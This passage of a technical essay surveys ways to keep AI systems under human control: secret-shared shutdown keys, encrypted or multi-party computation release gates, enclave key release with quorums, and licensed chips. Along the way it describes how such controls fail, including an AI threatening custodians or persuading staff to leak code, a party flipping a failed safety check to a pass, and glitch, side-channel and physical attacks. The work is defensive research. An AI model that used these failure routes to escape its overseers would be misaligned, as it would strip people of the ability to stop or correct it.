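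Under an *m*-of-*n* rule, *n* − *m* + 1 custodians can stop the AI permanently by destroying their shares. That means three custodians under a three-of-five rule, but only one under a five-of-five rule, where a single custodian could do it by accident. The same number can also stop the AI by refusing to take part, but they can later change their minds. If nobody kept a copy, destroying the shares prevents anyone from later persuading or threatening those custodians into restarting the AI.

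One reader replied that a shutdown switch for the server room, with keys held by several people, would do nearly the same job, and that the switch "was never the weak part". The AI could exploit a hardware flaw, persuade an employee to give its source code to people who would run it without encryption, or threaten the custodians. It could also be so helpful that people put it in charge of everything.

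The proposer answered that someone who steals the encrypted model cannot use it without the key. This is an advantage over a power switch, which affects only the machines connected to it. Encryption protects the trained weights but not the method of making them, so someone with the source code and enough computers could train a new, unencrypted model.

The proposer also wanted the custodians to be anonymous, so that the AI could not identify and threaten them. But outsiders can't check that anonymous custodians are independent of one another, or even that they are different people.

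Another reader pointed out that custodians can recognize bad behaviour only by reading the decrypted output, which makes them the weakest part of the scheme. The proposer agreed, and called the scheme a marginal improvement on a physical switch, to be used alongside one. If the output is dangerous to read, or explains how to do something dangerous, a custodian who decrypts it to judge it has already released it. Christiano's box handles this better in principle, because a program checks the answer before anyone reads it.

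### Sharing control among institutions

The essay that judged encrypted boxing infeasible because of its cost also argues that, if it worked, the resulting concentration of power could be as dangerous as a misaligned AI. Whoever held the keys and ran the safety checks would decide whether to release a superintelligent system.

The essay's alternative is to give shares of an FHE key to several trusted parties, such as representatives of different countries. The parties use MPC to train and test the encrypted AI together, so none of them sees the whole process. If the AI passes the tests, at least *m* of the *n* parties must agree before anyone can decrypt it. The same parties can hold the keys and run the computers, or one group can hold the keys while another runs the computers. Using two groups is harder to organize, but it also makes it harder for one side to take over. An earlier version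 of the essay considered publishing all outputs to discourage collusion, but then everyone would receive whatever the AI produced.

The essay estimates that MPC would slow the computation by another factor of 100 or more. Together with its figure for FHE, that would make the whole scheme 100,000 to 100 million times slower than ordinary computing.

Parties can share control without this overhead. FHE already hides the computation from whoever runs it, so splitting the key is enough, and this adds only milliseconds to each decryption. If the parties worry that one operator will run the wrong program, three operators can run the same encrypted computation and compare results, which triples the computation. Parties that compute on shares do not need FHE.

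*EncFormer* (2026) describes hybrid systems that do the large matrix multiplications under FHE and most of the remaining steps with MPC. Converting data between the two adds overhead, but a hybrid can still be faster than FHE alone.

### Adding and multiplying shares

The July 2026 reply to Christiano avoids FHE by using protocols that two groups of cryptographers discovered independently in the 1980s. The protocols' security rests on the same reasoning as Shamir's scheme. Lysandre Terrisse, who wrote the reply, had first hoped to use a quantum computer. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes a form of FHE that would need no unproven mathematical assumption and would make programs at most three times slower. Terrisse later showed that this scheme was flawed, in a post listed on LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* page.

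Three parties hold shares of every number in the computation, including the AI's code. Suppose that two of the secret numbers are 3 and 4. The person who supplies them puts 3 on the line 3 + 2*x* and 4 on the line 4 + *x*, and gives each party one point from each line. Each party then adds or multiplies its own two shares, modulo 11:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
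| Share of 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Sum of the two shares | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Product of the two shares | 3 | 9 | 8 |

The sums 10, 2 and 5 are the shares of 7 from the earlier example, and 7 is the sum of the secrets 3 and 4. This works because adding two lines gives another line whose value at 0 is the sum of the two secrets. The parties can add without exchanging any messages.

Multiplication is harder. The three products combine as

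3 × 3 − 3 × 9 + 8 = −10

which is 1 modulo 11. This is correct, because 3 × 4 = 12 is also 1 modulo 11. But recovering the answer took all three shares, and the formula for two shares gives 2 × 3 − 9 = −3, or 8, which is wrong. The product of two lines is a parabola, in this case 1 + 2*x*² modulo 11, and it takes three points to determine a parabola. If the parties multiplied by another line, they would get a cubic curve, which takes four points to determine, and there are only three parties. They therefore have to turn the parabola back into a line after each multiplication:

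1. Each party picks a random number and shares it twice, once on a line and once on a parabola. Everyone adds up the shares they receive. The parties now hold two sets of shares of the same random total, which nobody knows. Suppose that the total is 4, the parabola shares are 8, 7 and 1, and the line shares are 9, 3 and 8.
2. Each party adds its parabola share to its product. The results are 0, 5 and 9.
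3. The parties announce these results and combine them: 3 × 0 − 3 × 5 + 9 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. This is the product plus the random total, so it reveals nothing about the product.
4. Each party subtracts its line share from 5. The new shares are 7, 2 and 8.

The new shares lie on a line, so any two of them are enough to recover the product, and the parties can now multiply again. The first two shares, for example, give 2 × 7 − 2 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11.

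Any program can be built from additions and multiplications, so the three parties can run an AI this way, with each seeing only random numbers. Terrisse argues, as Christiano did, that the AI cannot visibly affect a party's computer without revealing something about its own code, which the protocol rules out. Here the conclusion holds even against someone with unlimited computing power. The protocol needs at least three parties because two provably cannot compute even the logical AND of two secret bits with this kind of security.

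### What computing on shares costs

Terrisse tested the protocol on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. A large pattern in the Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, took about one second per step, roughly three times as long as without the protocol. Rule 60, which needs only additions, ran at about 133,000 steps per second on a row of 256 cells, while Rule 110, which also needs multiplications, ran at about 4,000.

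This demonstration represented all three parties as lists of numbers inside a single Python program, so no messages crossed a network. Terrisse is right that, for a fixed number of parties, the protocol slows any program by only a constant factor. For language models on real networks, however, that factor is far larger than three.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run language models and similar networks under cryptographic protection. The table below gives its figures for producing one token with four of them. The first results column is for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the second is a projection for a model with 70 billion.

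| Method and system | 7–13 billion parameters | 70 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Three parties computing on shares (PUMA) | 164 seconds, 2.1 GB of messages | 27 minutes, 21 GB |
| Two parties, FHE and MPC combined (BumbleBee) | 832 seconds, 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours, 18 GB |
| FHE alone, one request at a time (NEXUS) | about 28 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Two parties and a dealer (SIGMA), preparation excluded | 23–38 seconds, 12–19 GB | 115 seconds, 58 GB |

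The comparison is rough, because Das and colleagues found only one pair of systems, out of 1,891 possible pairs, tested under conditions similar enough to compare directly. Still, computing on shares appears to be about ten times faster than FHE. At 164 seconds per token, excluding the time to process the prompt, a 500-token answer takes about 23 hours, compared with about nine days for the encrypted version of Llama-3-8B. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) puts PUMA at about five minutes per token. Without protection, a 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds, and Das and colleagues estimate that the protected versions are 1,000 to 100,000 times slower.

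This is partly because language models do more than add and multiply. Between matrix multiplications, they apply functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. These steps take little computation on an ordinary chip, but on shares each one takes several rounds of messages between the parties.

Most measurements suggest that the network is the main bottleneck. *Comet* (2025) reports that two models with about 7 billion parameters needed more than an hour to generate 16 tokens over a 5-gigabit-per-second connection, with communication taking over 90% of that time. But *Federated Inference* (2026) found a substantial slowdown even without a network, and the slowdown grew as more parties took part. PUMA's figures also suggest that the amount of data is not always the problem. Sending its 2.1 gigabytes over its developers' 20-gigabit-per-second network takes about a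 second, so nearly all of the 164 seconds must have gone to computation and waiting for replies.

The network matters more for a release gate, because independent institutions will not keep their machines in the same room. Sending 2.1 gigabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes almost three minutes. Distance also adds a delay that faster equipment cannot remove. A signal between opposite sides of the Earth takes at least 0.04 seconds, so a computation with 1,000 successive rounds of messages would spend at least 40 seconds waiting. The parties can prepare their random numbers in advance and send messages for independent multiplications together, but they can't start a step that depends on an earlier one until the earlier step's messages arrive.

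Researchers have greatly reduced the amount of data the parties exchange. According to *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a system from 2022 sent 281 gigabytes to run BERT-Base, a small model that analyses text, while one from 2023 needed about 1 gigabyte. The 2023 system uses function secret sharing, in which the parties receive keys in advance that let them compute complicated functions with few messages. *FuseFSS* (2026), a newer version of the method, ran a larger model, BERT-large, on 128 tokens in 3 seconds, with two servers exchanging 2.4 gigabytes.

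These keys are large. *FuseFSS* used up 37 gigabytes of them in a single run. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project 1.4 terabytes per request, which would take about 20 minutes to deliver over a fast local network. A dealer also has to generate the keys, so the parties again rely on one person's honesty.

Progress towards larger models has stalled. The largest model that any of the 62 systems ran with conventional protection for the whole model had 13 billion parameters, and that was in 2024. A commenter on *ai safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption* thought that even a tenfold slowdown would be hard to accept for this kind of box, and expected developers to choose protection against side channels with much less overhead. At present, three-party computation could suit a question that a model of about 7 billion parameters can answer and that is worth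 waiting a day for.

### Holding back the answer

In Terrisse's version, the three parties send their shares of the answer back to the person who supplied the program, and only that person combines them. This protects the parties from the AI, but one person can still read everything.

The protocol becomes a release gate with a small change: the parties keep their shares of the answer, and nobody can read it until enough of them send their shares to the recipient. In the example above, the shares of the product were 7, 2 and 8. A recipient with only the 7 knows nothing about the answer, but one more share reveals it.

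The parties can also run Christiano's checking program on the shares. They first reveal only whether the answer passed, and delete their shares if it failed. If it passed, each party can ask its staff for approval before sending its share. The staff have not seen the answer, so they have to decide from the original request and the result of the check. Alternatively, the parties can first release the answer to a few trusted readers, who are then in the same position as the custodians of the kill switch.

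Every approver here also runs part of the computation. In the three-party example, multiplying takes all three parties, but any two can read a result. One party can therefore stop the AI by switching off its own machine, but it cannot prevent the other two from reading an answer that already exists.

The mathematics also limits the choice of quorum. A quorum of *k* requires curves of degree *k* − 1, and multiplying two of them gives a curve of degree 2*k* − 2, which takes 2*k* − 1 points to determine. The protocol therefore needs at least 2*k* − 1 parties, which allows two-of-three, three-of-five or four-of-seven. Five parties could share the final answer under a four-of-five rule, but this would give them little protection because any three could combine their shares from earlier in the computation to work out the answer. Threshold decryption has no such limit, so it suits rules that require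 more than a bare majority.

### No hard problems, but other assumptions

Terrisse says that the protocol needs no computational assumptions, meaning that its secrecy does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve. That is true of the shares, but the proof assumes that each party has its own source of random numbers, that every pair of parties can communicate privately, and that everyone follows the protocol.

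Private communication is difficult under these conditions because ordinary internet encryption assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, and the protocol is meant to avoid that assumption. The alternative is a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. At PUMA's 2.1 gigabytes per token, a 500-token answer would use up about a terabyte of pads, which couriers would have to deliver in advance. Terrisse suggests linking secure facilities with guarded cables instead. The random numbers also have to be truly random, because a program that stretches a short seed into a long string relies on a hard problem as well. The fastest systems use function secret sharing, which depends on such a program, so they do not offer the kind of secrecy that Terrisse wants.

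Dishonest parties are a bigger problem. Suppose that in step 3 of the multiplication, the first party announces 4 instead of 0. The combined number becomes 3 × 4 − 3 × 5 + 9 = 6 instead of 5, and the shared product becomes 2 instead of 1. The first party can always add 1 to the result by adding 4 to its announcement, even without knowing the result. The second party can do the same by subtracting 4, and the third by adding 1. If the result is the outcome of the safety check, with 0 for fail and 1 for pass, a single party can turn a fail into a pass. The others won't notice, because a parabola or a line passes through any three points that the parties announce.

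The protocols from the 1980s include extra steps to deal with cheating, but these work only if fewer than a third of the parties cheat. A group of three therefore couldn't tolerate even one cheat and would need a fourth party. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume that everyone follows the protocol, and only four are designed to withstand parties that don't. SPDZ, a widely used protocol that Wong describes, attaches authentication codes to the shares so that the parties can detect tampering. Its usual preparation phase relies on encryption, so its security depends on a computational problem being hard to solve. Accepting that assumption is probably worthwhile for a release gate, since a dishonest institution seems a more immediate danger than an attacker with unlimited computing power.

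Secrecy also ends if enough parties pool their shares. Any two of the three can together read the answer, the model's weights and all the intermediate values, and the third cannot detect this. Threshold FHE has the same weakness if *k* approvers collude, so replacing it with MPC adds no new assumption about collusion.

Splitting a key or computation into shares helps only if different people control the shares. *A bit more on Twitter/X’s new encrypted messaging*, a cryptographer's post about a service that spreads users' keys over several servers, stresses that such systems depend on different parties running the servers. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested computations with up to 63 parties on 11 servers, all from Alibaba Cloud. That setup is reasonable for measuring speed, but if a real release gate used it, a cloud company with access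 to all the servers could read everything.

Side channels can have the same effect as collusion. In three-party computation, an eavesdropper who picks up the shares from two machines' radio emissions can read the secrets, whereas emissions from a machine that runs FHE are useless to an eavesdropper. Terrisse notes that researchers have confirmed such leaks at distances of up to 87.5 metres, and recommends keeping the machines at least a kilometre apart, in shielded rooms and preferably underground.

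## Model weights that decrypt only on approved machines

An enclave avoids most of the computational overhead of FHE and three-party computation because the model inside it computes on ordinary readable numbers. The weights stay encrypted outside the enclave, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation shows that it is running an approved program. In exchange for the speed, everyone involved has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

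Inference is running a trained model to get answers, and confidential inference is doing so in an enclave. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes three parties. The model owner, usually the company that trained the model, wants to keep the weights secret. The data owner, usually the user, wants to keep the prompt and the answer secret. The service provider, often a cloud company, is the operator because it runs the machines. Each party treats the other two as possible attackers.

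### One request from start to finish

In the guide's reference design, a request works as follows:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays inside a key service. Both encrypted files can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. A loader program on the provider's machine starts the enclave. The enclave can communicate with the outside only through one fixed channel.
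3. The enclave generates a fresh key pair. The hardware computes a hash of the enclave's program and signs an attestation that contains the hash and the new public key.
4. The enclave sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the hash with those of approved programs.
5. If everything matches, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The provider relays this message but cannot read it.
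6. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads the model.
7. The user's software checks an attestation from the enclave and encrypts the prompt with the public key in it.
8. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and encrypts the answer so that only the user can read it.

In a simpler version, the provider decrypts the prompt when it arrives and passes it to the enclave. That still protects the weights, but the provider can read every prompt and answer. A release gate would need the full version, because otherwise the provider would see each answer before anyone had approved it.

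Large models run on GPUs, which are separate from the processor that hosts the enclave. Nvidia's recent GPUs have their own protected mode, with an encrypted connection to the enclave and a separate attestation. A provider can also attach an ordinary GPU to an enclave, but the data then crosses the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure.

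### Earlier ways to lock a model

Before GPUs had protected modes, researchers tried to make the model itself depend on a secret key. *Deep-Lock* (Alam and colleagues, 2020) encrypted every weight of a small image-recognition network with its own key, derived from one master key. The network did no better than chance with the wrong master key and worked normally with the right one, although predictions took more than twice as long. Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) trained networks in which a secret key reversed the sign of certain neurons' inputs. A wrong key reduced accuracy by 70 to 80%, but a thief with a small part of the training data could retrain the network and recover most of the lost accuracy.

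These encryption schemes were meant to make stolen weights useless. They do little to stop an authorized user from copying the model, because the key and the decrypted weights end up in the memory of that user's machine.

An enclave can hide the key, but early enclaves ran only on ordinary processors, which are slow at running neural networks. Slalom, a 2019 system by Tramèr and Boneh, therefore gave the heavy multiplications to an unprotected GPU and disguised the user's data. Suppose the GPU must multiply an input of 4 by a weight of 6. The enclave adds a random number, 9, to the input and sends 13. The GPU returns 6 × 13 = 78. The enclave has already calculated 6 × 9 = 54, and subtracts it to get 24. The GPU never receives the original input, but it needs the weight to do the multiplication, so Slalom protects the input and exposes the weights, as *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA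 Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out.

*Amulet* (2025) tries to hide both the weights and the user's requests from the unprotected GPU. The user's device downloads encrypted weights, and its enclave receives the key after attestation and decrypts them. The enclave then scrambles the weights and disguises each request before sending them to the GPU. Other developers release altered weights that anyone can run, but that run slowly without authorization. TaylorMLP, for example, makes a model up to eight times slower for unauthorized users. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) formally defines what such schemes must prevent, including recovery of the original weights and running the model at full speed. Researchers can use these definitions to prove whether a scheme works, whereas the 2020 locks were supported only by experiments.

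### What enclaves cost on current GPUs

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two language models on one H100 with and without protection. With protection, users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token, and throughput (tokens per second across all users) fell by 15% and 17%. The paper reports the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower, protected throughput.

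Three other groups tested Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and all three work for companies with a commercial interest in enclaves. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the B200. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) and Nvidia's own *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* tested the B300. In the table, vLLM and SGLang are programs that serve language models to many users at once.

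| Chip and task | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| H100, generating text | 15–17% |
| B200, generating text, well-configured software | about 1–3% |
| B200, generating text, standard software | 30–40% |
| B200, training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| B300, generating text, vLLM | 13–27% |
| B300, generating text, SGLang with modifications | 1–7.5% |

Protected mode hardly slows the GPU's own calculations. In Yin and Wang's tests, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The delay comes from sending commands and data between the CPU and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. In a test program that imitates a language model, one step of text generation needed about 181 commands and took 2.41 times as long as without protection. When they recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single command,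 it took only 1.04 times as long. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on Nvidia's H200, where the slowdown shrinks as prompts get longer and the GPU handles more of them at once.

This probably explains most of the disagreement about the B300. NVIDIA used a version of SGLang modified to avoid waiting for small transfers. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one test by changing a single vLLM setting. Their figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

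Even a 40% loss is minor compared with FHE and three-party computation, which slow a language model by a factor of 1,000 or more. An enclave can run models with hundreds of billions of parameters at conversational speed. However, the Blackwell measurements cover at most one machine with eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid expect encryption to be harder when a model is spread over several machines, but they did not measure it.

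### Who can release the key

Anyone who controls the key service can decrypt the weights without using the enclave. The easiest place to put the service is in the model owner's account with the cloud company that runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an intruder who takes over the administrator's account there can find the encrypted weights in storage, add themselves to the policy that controls who may decrypt, and decrypt the weights. The attestation check still works, but the intruder no longer has to pass it. The cloud company could do the same, since it runs the key service.

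A model owner can instead run the service on its own machine, which removes the cloud company's access but requires the owner to write secure software to check attestations. The service can also run inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the research institute RAND effectively calls for this when a model's theft would be especially dangerous. It is awkward in practice because some enclaves have no permanent storage, so a service inside one must run continuously or lose its keys.

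For especially risky models, the guide suggests keeping the key service disconnected until someone needs to load the weights. If a person has to connect it by hand, that person becomes an approver.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns key release to a separate authority, which maintains the list of approved programs but by default does not administer the machines. The model provider writes the release policy and, in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, loads it with the keys into a key service on the customer's premises. The platform operator then starts the protected machine. Cloud companies offer similar checks. In a Microsoft example, a key's policy requires a statement from Microsoft's attestation service that the machine has a genuine AMD processor and meets Azure's requirements. Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* describes a service that can also look up the program's hash in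 a public register on a blockchain before sending a key.

If developers find a flaw in an enclave program, they need to remove its hash from the approved list as well as replace the program. Otherwise an attacker can run the old version, which the key service still accepts, and use the flaw to extract the weights.

### Requiring several approvals

The simplest quorum has two members, as in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, where the client and the model owner each check the enclave independently before giving it their secrets. If either refuses, the enclave lacks secrets it needs.

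QuorumOS, an operating system for enclaves, extends this to larger groups. A document called the manifest lists the program, its settings and the members of the quorum. When an enclave starts, a minimum number of members must each check its attestation against the manifest and then send a key share. The enclave combines the shares into the key and starts the program. An administrator cannot get the key by editing a policy, because the key does not exist until enough members have sent their shares.

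*EigenAI* (2026), a system for checking AI outputs, also splits its key with a *t*-of-*n* scheme such as Shamir's. Servers hold the shares and release them automatically to any enclave with a valid attestation. This protects against the theft of a few servers' shares, but it doesn't add a decision about whether the model should run. If all the servers use the same checking software, one bug can make them all accept an invalid attestation.

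Fortanix's *Securing Enterprise Applications and AI Pipelines with Attestation Gated Secure Key Release* describes a commercial key service that, according to the company, lets customers require a quorum in addition to attestation. Updates to the enclave program also need approval, since an update can remove any check the old program made. Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* describes a process in which a new version takes effect only after enough signers approve its hash. The hosted service requires approval from two of four signers and has no waiting period. Customers who run their own copy can set a higher threshold and add a delay for review.

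All these quorums approve the start of a program. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, after which requests run without further checks. A committee that releases the key therefore authorizes every answer the model gives until someone shuts it down. Because the assembled key is in the enclave's memory, members who change their minds can't take their shares back and can only withhold them the next time the program starts.

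An enclave could also let approvers release answers individually. It would encrypt each answer with a public key whose private key is split among the approvers, who would use threshold decryption to release it. *EigenAI* already encrypts its outputs under a split key, but it does so to let other enclaves repeat the computation and check the result. An enclave can also attach a signed statement to each encrypted answer, identifying the program that produced it and recording whether it passed a check. Approvers could then check where a ciphertext came from without repeating the computation, which they might have to do with FHE. They would still have to judge each answer without reading it.

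### Locking the weights during training

Most designs encrypt the weights only after training, so the developer at first has an unencrypted copy that a thief can target instead of the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying that copy as soon as the weights are encrypted or training the model inside an enclave, so that not even the developer can read the weights.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) presents model locking, which is built into the chips, as one part of a system for pausing AI development. A secure processor controls everything that enters or leaves the GPU and encrypts any weights before they leave. Researchers can train and test the model on these chips, but they cannot run it elsewhere without a decryption key. An outside body, such as a regulator or a group of safety evaluators, holds the key and assesses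 the model before releasing the key. In a more advanced version, several bodies must jointly authorize the release, so no government or company could decide alone.

Approving model releases suits a committee better than approving text, because releases are rare and the approvers can test a model for weeks before they decide. The slowdown should not be a serious obstacle, at least on one machine, since Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of only 10 to 13% for protected training on eight GPUs.

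This approach requires chips that do not yet exist. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that developing them would take one to five years of research. Governments would also have to require developers to use the chips for large training runs. Inspectors could audit training centres and watch for unauthorized public releases of models.

Model locking also does not prevent misuse by the laboratory that trained the model, Al Ramiah and colleagues say, because the laboratory can run it on its own locked chips. The researchers who test the model read its answers and could train a second, unlocked model to imitate those answers. If a model is dangerous to use at all, the approvals would have to come before training or before each use.

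### Answering only signed questions

Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari's *Policy-based Access to Powerful Models* proposes checking each question before it reaches the model. It is a research plan that Tiwari wrote as a doctoral student in cryptography, not a description of a working system.

The plan uses policy-based signatures. An authority chooses a policy *P*, which is a test that gives 1 for an acceptable question and 0 for any other. It then gives each user a signing key with a built-in restriction: the key can produce a valid signature on a question *q* only if

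*P*(*q*) = 1

The user sends the question and the signature to an enclave that holds the model. The enclave checks the signature and answers only if it is valid. A user would have to break the cryptography to get an answer to a forbidden question. The authority could give selected research laboratories keys with looser policies.

The company's servers could run the test instead, but Tiwari argues that this would mean trusting everyone with access to those servers, any of whom might switch the test off. That argument is weaker when the model runs in an enclave, because the enclave could run the test itself and its attestation would show that it does. Signatures still have the advantage of leaving a record of who asked what. They would also let a regulator keep parts of its policy secret from the company and its users, who could otherwise study the rules for gaps.

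The main risk Tiwari names is that the range of workable policies may be limited. A policy has to be precise enough to write as a circuit of logical operations. It is easy to write a circuit that checks whether a question follows an approved template, but hard to write one that detects questions that would help someone build a weapon. The signature also covers only the question, and a harmless question can get a dangerous answer. Several authorities could share control if the enclave required a signature from each, but they would all be approving questions without seeing the answers.

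### What an attestation proves

An attestation shows which program the hardware loaded. In confidential inference, that program is usually a general-purpose loader that can run many different models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require a general-purpose loader because the program is normally not encrypted, so anyone who took it apart could find any of the model owner's secrets in it. Because such a loader contains nothing specific to the model, its hash does not identify which model is running.

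*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an enclave that hashes the model weights when it starts and signs the hash. The enclave also links each answer to the hashes of its inputs, so anyone can verify that a particular model, given a particular prompt and instructions, produced that answer. Signing every answer in hardware would be slow, so the enclave creates its own signing key, which the hardware certifies once. The enclave can also sign a whole batch of answers with one signature.

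Approvers can use a hash of the weights to confirm that the model in use is the one safety evaluators tested. They still do not know whether a given answer is safe, because no evaluation covers every prompt. The enclave can run a checking program on each answer, and the attestation then proves that the check took place. If the program misses a dangerous answer, the enclave will release it with a valid attestation.

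A hash is also useless to approvers who don't know what the program does. NVIDIA says its protection does not cover a malicious program supplied by the model provider, flaws in the software that runs the model, or an application that records users' prompts. Someone has to read the source code and then check that the program in the enclave was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which every party compiles the same source code and should get an identical file. Each approver can then calculate the expected hash independently. If only one party compiles the program, the others have to trust that it added nothing to the code.

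The attestation leaves out some equipment. On Nvidia's B300 servers, several GPUs can work together through a shared network of switches. Yin and Wang found that customers could verify the processor and the GPUs, but could not get proof of which software controlled the switches or how it had configured them.

### Leasing a model to an untrusted operator

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, worked with the company Mithril Security on a demonstration in which the operator is also the customer. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) describes a custodian who owns a powerful model and a borrower who wants to run it on their own machines. The custodian wants guarantees that the borrower cannot read the weights, that the custodian will receive reliable reports of how much the borrower uses the model,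 and that the custodian can shut the model down.

With ordinary software, the borrower could copy the weights without the custodian noticing. In the demonstration, the model runs in an Intel enclave with the code for the usage reports and the off-switch. The borrower can't remove the reporting code or the off-switch, because the changed program would have a different hash and would not get the key to decrypt the weights. The Institute suggests that the United States could lease advanced models to its allies this way, while the allies keep their own data secret.

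The borrower still controls the power and the network. Turning the model off does not matter, but disconnecting the network could block the custodian's order to stop. For the off-switch to work reliably, the enclave has to stop by itself unless it keeps receiving fresh permission to continue.

The Institute said the demonstration was not necessarily ready for use. It ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, which made it slow, and some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures. GPUs with protected modes have since solved most of the speed problem.

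Researchers have shown practical physical attacks on commercial enclaves, so an operator who owns the machine and can work on it undisturbed may still be able to read what is inside. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that AMD and Intel exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats their enclaves are meant to withstand. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that a cloud company's customers don't have to trust its administrators, but because of this exclusion they do have to trust the company not to tamper with the running hardware.

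That assumption may be reasonable for a large cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to lose, but it is a poor one for the borrower in the Institute's example, who owns the machine and is the person the custodian distrusts. An enclave would probably stop a borrower's ordinary employees or a thief who breaks in over the internet, but a custodian who leases a valuable model to a foreign government should expect a far more capable attacker.

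Standard attestation also shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is. Attackers could buy the same model of processor and run the approved program in their own laboratory. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* considers using processors' individual identifiers to tie an attestation to a particular provider's infrastructure. A key service could then accept only chips known to be in a guarded data centre. For the most dangerous models, RAND recommends enclaves with built-in protection against physical attacks, according to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The manufacturers of today's commercial enclaves do not promise this protection.

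## Chips that compute only under a licence several parties have signed

Under chip licensing, an AI accelerator (a GPU or similar chip that does the arithmetic for large models) works only while it has a valid licence, and its designers can require several approvers to sign that licence. Without one, the chip can't train or run any model. Encrypted weights, by contrast, stop an operator from copying one model but don't prevent the same chips from training or running others.

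### What a licence contains

A chip licence is a short signed message that permits a particular chip to do a stated amount or kind of work until the licence runs out. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the exchange:

1. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The owner sends the nonce to whoever holds the signing key.
2. If the key-holder approves, they sign a licence for that nonce and return it.
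3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the chip stops.

The nonce ties the licence to one chip, and the licence can't be reused because the chip generates a new nonce for the next one. Petrie estimates that after a million chips have run for five years, the chance of a 128-bit nonce matching any earlier licence is about 1 in 10²⁵. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so an owner gains nothing by restarting it. In this design a licence expires after a set amount of work rather than on a date, although the key-holder can choose an amount that lasts several days.

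As with the off-switch for a leased model, the chip has to stop by default, because its owner could block an order to stop. Designers can choose how completely it stops. In Petrie's design, the chip becomes useless. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed GPU runs at 1% of its normal performance. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features under licence.

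The quickest way to introduce licences would be to change the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that new firmware could make existing accelerators depend on occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. However, the chip checks the firmware's signature at one moment during start-up. An attacker who disturbs the supply voltage at that moment can make the check wrongly pass, then run firmware that needs no licence.

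### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch spreads the licence check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block has its own nonce generator, signature checker and usage allowance. It also does a simple job the chip needs, such as sending data packets left or right. A block without a licence stops doing that job, and the chip's results become wrong. An attacker therefore has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas one successful attack on the firmware is enough to defeat a check run there.

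Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Ansari considers this budget tight once designers add protection against side channels and voltage glitches. Side channels are less of a concern for Petrie's main design, because each block stores only a public key and has no secret to leak. Glitch detectors would take space, but even if every block were ten times larger, a thousand blocks would still fit in 0.5% of the chip.

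Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, so that one mathematical breakthrough or design flaw doesn't unlock them all. One kind uses no cryptography and instead relies on 10,000 secret bits shared by the block and the key-holder. Each nonce picks out 50 of these bits, and a valid licence has to list them. After about 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded every one would know at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence, which means trying up to 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations. If the block accepts one guess per second, trying them all takes about a year.

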